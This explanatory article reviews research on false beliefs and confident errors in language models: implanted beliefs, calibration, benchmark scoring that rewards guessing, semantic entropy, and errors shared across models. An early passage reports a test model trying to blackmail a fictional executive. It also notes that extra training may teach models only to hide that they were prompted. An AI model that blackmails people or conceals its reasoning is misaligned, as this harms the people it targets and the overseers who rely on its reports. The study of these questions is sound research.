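*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more generally that checking whether SDF has implanted a belief is about as hard as checking whether any model holds any belief. Researchers know which documents the model was trained on, but they still have to infer what it believes from its answers and activations. The gravity example shows why this is hard, since one model treated the same law as true in one context and false in another.

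It may be more accurate to say that a model has a belief to some degree and across some range of contexts. By that standard, "belief" describes the most plausible SDF claims well, since they held up on all three measures, but it is a poor description of the gravity claim.

Training can also make the tests less trustworthy. Sutradhar and Roger gave some models a second round of training that rewarded them for acting on a false fact without mentioning the prompt. This improved the models' scores, but they may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes a fact, and they do not claim even that much for facts about the model's own situation. In one trial, telling the 27-billion-weight model that a test scenario was a real deployment did not clearly change how often it tried to blackmail a fictional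 executive. The model had seldom mentioned suspecting a test before, so the trial could not show whether it had accepted the claim.

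## Wrong answers that models repeat with confidence

Unlike researchers who implant a falsehood in a model, people who ask a chatbot an ordinary question don't know which answers to check, and they can seldom see what the model learned from. They judge the answer by how confident it sounds, ask again, or try another chatbot. These habits catch scattered mistakes fairly well but are much less useful when the sources share a mistake, because a model that learned the same false answer from many documents will tend to repeat it, and so will other models trained on those documents.

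### Calibrated to the text

Calibration is the match between a model's stated or computed confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Researchers often sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

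expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Perfect calibration gives 0.

Pretraining tends to calibrate a model to its training text. If all the model's high probabilities were slightly too high, scaling them down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so further training would tend to lower them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards preferred answers.

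Pretraining does not check whether the text is true. Suppose a model has learned answers to 1,000 questions, and 90% of the training documents that address each question agree on an answer. This majority answer is correct for 800 questions and a misconception for the other 200. Under greedy decoding, a model that matches the frequencies in its training data always gives the majority answer, with 90% confidence whether the answer is right or wrong.

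| Questions | Confidence | Documents that agree | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 where most documents are right | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 200 where most documents are wrong | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated to its text but somewhat overconfident about the world. If the documents had been right about 900 questions instead of 800, it would have been perfectly calibrated about the world too. It would still have given its 100 wrong answers with the same confidence as its 900 right ones, so a user could not have used confidence to tell them apart.

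### Why models guess

Models also give confident answers when their training text contains very little about a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that pretraining would produce wrong answers even if every training document were true. A birthday follows no rule, so a model can learn it only from a document that states it. The paper proves that, for arbitrary facts like this, a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the singleton rate, the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the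 number of things seen only once indicates how many have not been seen at all.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text, so it would not be calibrated.

Fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining on these benchmarks, so developers who tune a model to do well on them also train it to guess.

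Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table applies it to a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
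|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The remedy works only if the model's confidence reflects its real chance of being right. If the threshold for answering is 0.9, a model that is 95% sure of a widely repeated misconception should answer, and it will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models copy errors from their training text, but leave this case out of their formal analysis. Their argument therefore explains invented birthdays much better than it explains the errors in earlier sections, where the training text gave a definite but false answer.

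It is also doubtful that scoring explains most of the guessing, because developers who compete on the same benchmarks have produced models that guess at very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

The November figures below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

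| Model | Reported | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |

Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's rate fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and rose again with its successor, and Google's newer Carbon guesses more than Argon.

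These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they don't show how often a user receives a wrong answer. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 300 correctly and guesses on 40% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers and the second gives 280, despite its lower guessing rate.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall AA-Omniscience score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme above. When the test came out, only four of 40 models scored above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The test is now one of nine in the firm's main ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that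 model's high position partly to fewer hallucinations. So at least one prominent ranking now penalises guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues wanted.

### Semantic entropy

When a model guesses, it often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Semantic entropy uses this variation to detect errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described the method in the journal *Nature* in 2024. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

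1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" count as one answer.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p.
4. Add up −p ln p over all the groups.

In symbols,

H = −Σ p ln p

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. A high value means the answers vary a lot.

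| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All alike | 0 |
| Nine alike, one different | 0.33 |
| Seven of one, three of another | 0.61 |
| Two each of five answers | 1.61 |

Grouping answers by meaning is better than comparing their wording, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. But the formula doesn't account for whether the answers are true. Nine answers with the same meaning and one with a different meaning give a score of 0.33, even if the nine are wrong and the tenth is right.

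In the third row, seven answers are Leeds and three are Hull, which is what a frequency-matching model would typically produce for Anna Weir. The row's semantic entropy, 0.61, is also the lowest possible training loss in that example, because entropy is the loss that remains when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Semantic entropy therefore partly measures how much the sources disagreed.

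Entropy is better at detecting random errors than coherent ones. If a model gives the correct answer half the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten false answers, the entropy is 1.84. If all the false answers are the same, the entropy is 0.69. If 99% of the sources repeat one falsehood, it falls to 0.06, and the model appears almost certain.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it every time. For each wrong answer from greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly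 more.

The researchers then tested several error-detection methods on four models. They scored each method by AUC, here the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. The table gives each method's range of scores across the models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
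| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| That probe combined with one on a second model | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees the poor result for semantic entropy, because every sample of such an error agrees and no correct answer can look more consistent. The results for the other methods are more informative, because the definition doesn't require them to fail. The probes did best, but they needed labelled examples of right and wrong answers. When the researchers trained the single-model probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

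Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases that developers introduce in later training. Both seem plausible, since reinforcement learning can also make a model concentrate its probability on one answer.

Self-consistent errors can make agreement among a model's answers nearly useless as a sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The students sampled each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full model's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so it was only slightly more likely to be correct when agreement was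 strong.

Agreement among samples was a better sign of a correct answer with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, whose majority answers were wrong 48% of the time overall but 36% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Some of the agreement arose only because the models tended to favour options in certain positions. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and will get far fewer of these questions wrong, but Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on newer Claude models.

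### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word can miss an error that depends on the wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, therefore reworded each question in 30 ways, and also varied the instructions and the sampling settings. One of them, Yarin Gal, helped develop semantic entropy. The October 2026 study sorts wrong answers into three groups:

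- A semantic illusion is a wrong answer that the model corrects under at least one rewording or setting.
- A confabulation is one that stays wrong every time, without any expression of doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never answers correctly but for which it sometimes admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Overshadowing can cause similar errors in models. If Anna Weir was born in Leeds, a model that answers "Hull" only when asked where she "hails from" also has a semantic illusion.

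The researchers tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors responded more strongly to expressed uncertainty than to either kind of confident error, so they were best at flagging answers in which the model had already told the user it was unsure. Correction methods worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which were hard to fix even when the researchers supplied outside information.

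Part of the problem is how researchers define "hallucination." One team examined 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. When the team surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so. A detector can therefore score well overall but be of little use on confident errors.

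Whether an error is labeled a confabulation or a semantic illusion depends on how many rewordings of the question researchers try. An additional rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, though the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. A single correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has stored a fact. For the typical semantic illusion, one model answered only 17% of rewordings correctly and the other 13%, and some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses if the question has few possible answers.

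### Questions about related facts

Another way to test an answer is to ask about the facts around it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed such a test in *Illusions of Confidence?* (January 2026). They began with 995 questions that a Qwen model with 30 billion weights had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context to the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on that name.

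To predict which answers would hold up, the researchers collected 2,000 facts with an average of about eight related questions each. The score for a fact is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the m related questions. The second part is a geometric mean, so a single very low rate pulls the whole score down.

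Suppose a model always answers two questions correctly. It answers four questions related to the first correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time, which gives a score of 0.71. For four questions related to the second, the rates are 90%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.27. Repeating the original two questions would not reveal this difference.

The researchers tested four models on facts that each model always answered correctly, comparing the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Pressure from other agents in the prompt lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 18.7 percentage points in the high-scoring groups and by 22.6 to 28.8 in the low-scoring ones. Related knowledge therefore makes an answer more stable, but even high-scoring answers were far from secure.

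The test can't yet check a doubtful answer, because calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers to the main question and all the related ones. The experiments also covered only answers that were initially correct, so a low score indicated a fragile correct answer rather than a wrong one.

A version of the test that doesn't rely on known answers could look for contradictions. If a model names Paul Orme as Anna Weir's teacher, a program could ask it when Orme died and when Weir was born. This would expose an isolated error, but a falsehood that fits the model's other answers would pass. For example, the models trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F also gave answers consistent with it about commercial ovens and maintenance budgets.

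### When several models agree

In April 2024, chatbots from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all described bixonimania, a fictitious disease, as real. At least two of them were probably repeating claims from pages by the same research team.

The value of a second opinion depends on whether models make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose five models each get 30% of questions wrong, always with the same wrong answer, and a user accepts the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three models are wrong is

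10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%

If the models always fail together, it is 30%, and the vote achieves nothing.

Shared sources would produce something in between. Suppose all the models have learned the same falsehoods about 20% of the questions and make independent errors on 12.5% of the others. Each model is still wrong on 30% of the questions.

| Number of models | Independent errors | Shared falsehoods on 20% of questions | Identical errors |
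|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 21% | 30% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 20% | 30% |

Adding models to a majority vote helps a great deal when their errors are independent, but when the models share falsehoods, the majority's error rate cannot fall below 20%, however many models vote.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Being from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models more often chose the same wrong answers, even when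 they came from different companies and had different designs.

A likely explanation is that better models make fewer scattered mistakes, so most of their remaining errors come from misconceptions and hard questions they have in common. But some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will be counted as sharing an error, and accurate models will give that answer most often.

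*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a user who didn't know the law could not have told which one.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate how often at least one model in a group can answer a question, because a model may pick the right letter by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared two versions of the same science questions. The models almost never all failed the same question when it came with answer options, but they sometimes did when they had to write their own answers.

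Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The formula is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

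An earlier result from Tan and colleagues appears more encouraging. When a Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a much larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that Llama got right. The Qwen and Llama models also had to write their own answers, so they had more ways to differ. A second model can therefore catch many confident errors, especially if it is more capable, but its agreement is weaker evidence than its disagreement.

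Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case in which two models judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 raises this to 2.1%, and the maximum is 5%, when the better model's errors are all shared.

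A November 2026 study covered 15 open models and five sets of claims. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families made little difference. When the researchers used a simple truth probe to read each model's judgement, mixing families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

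Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one is false. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and this check can't detect the error.
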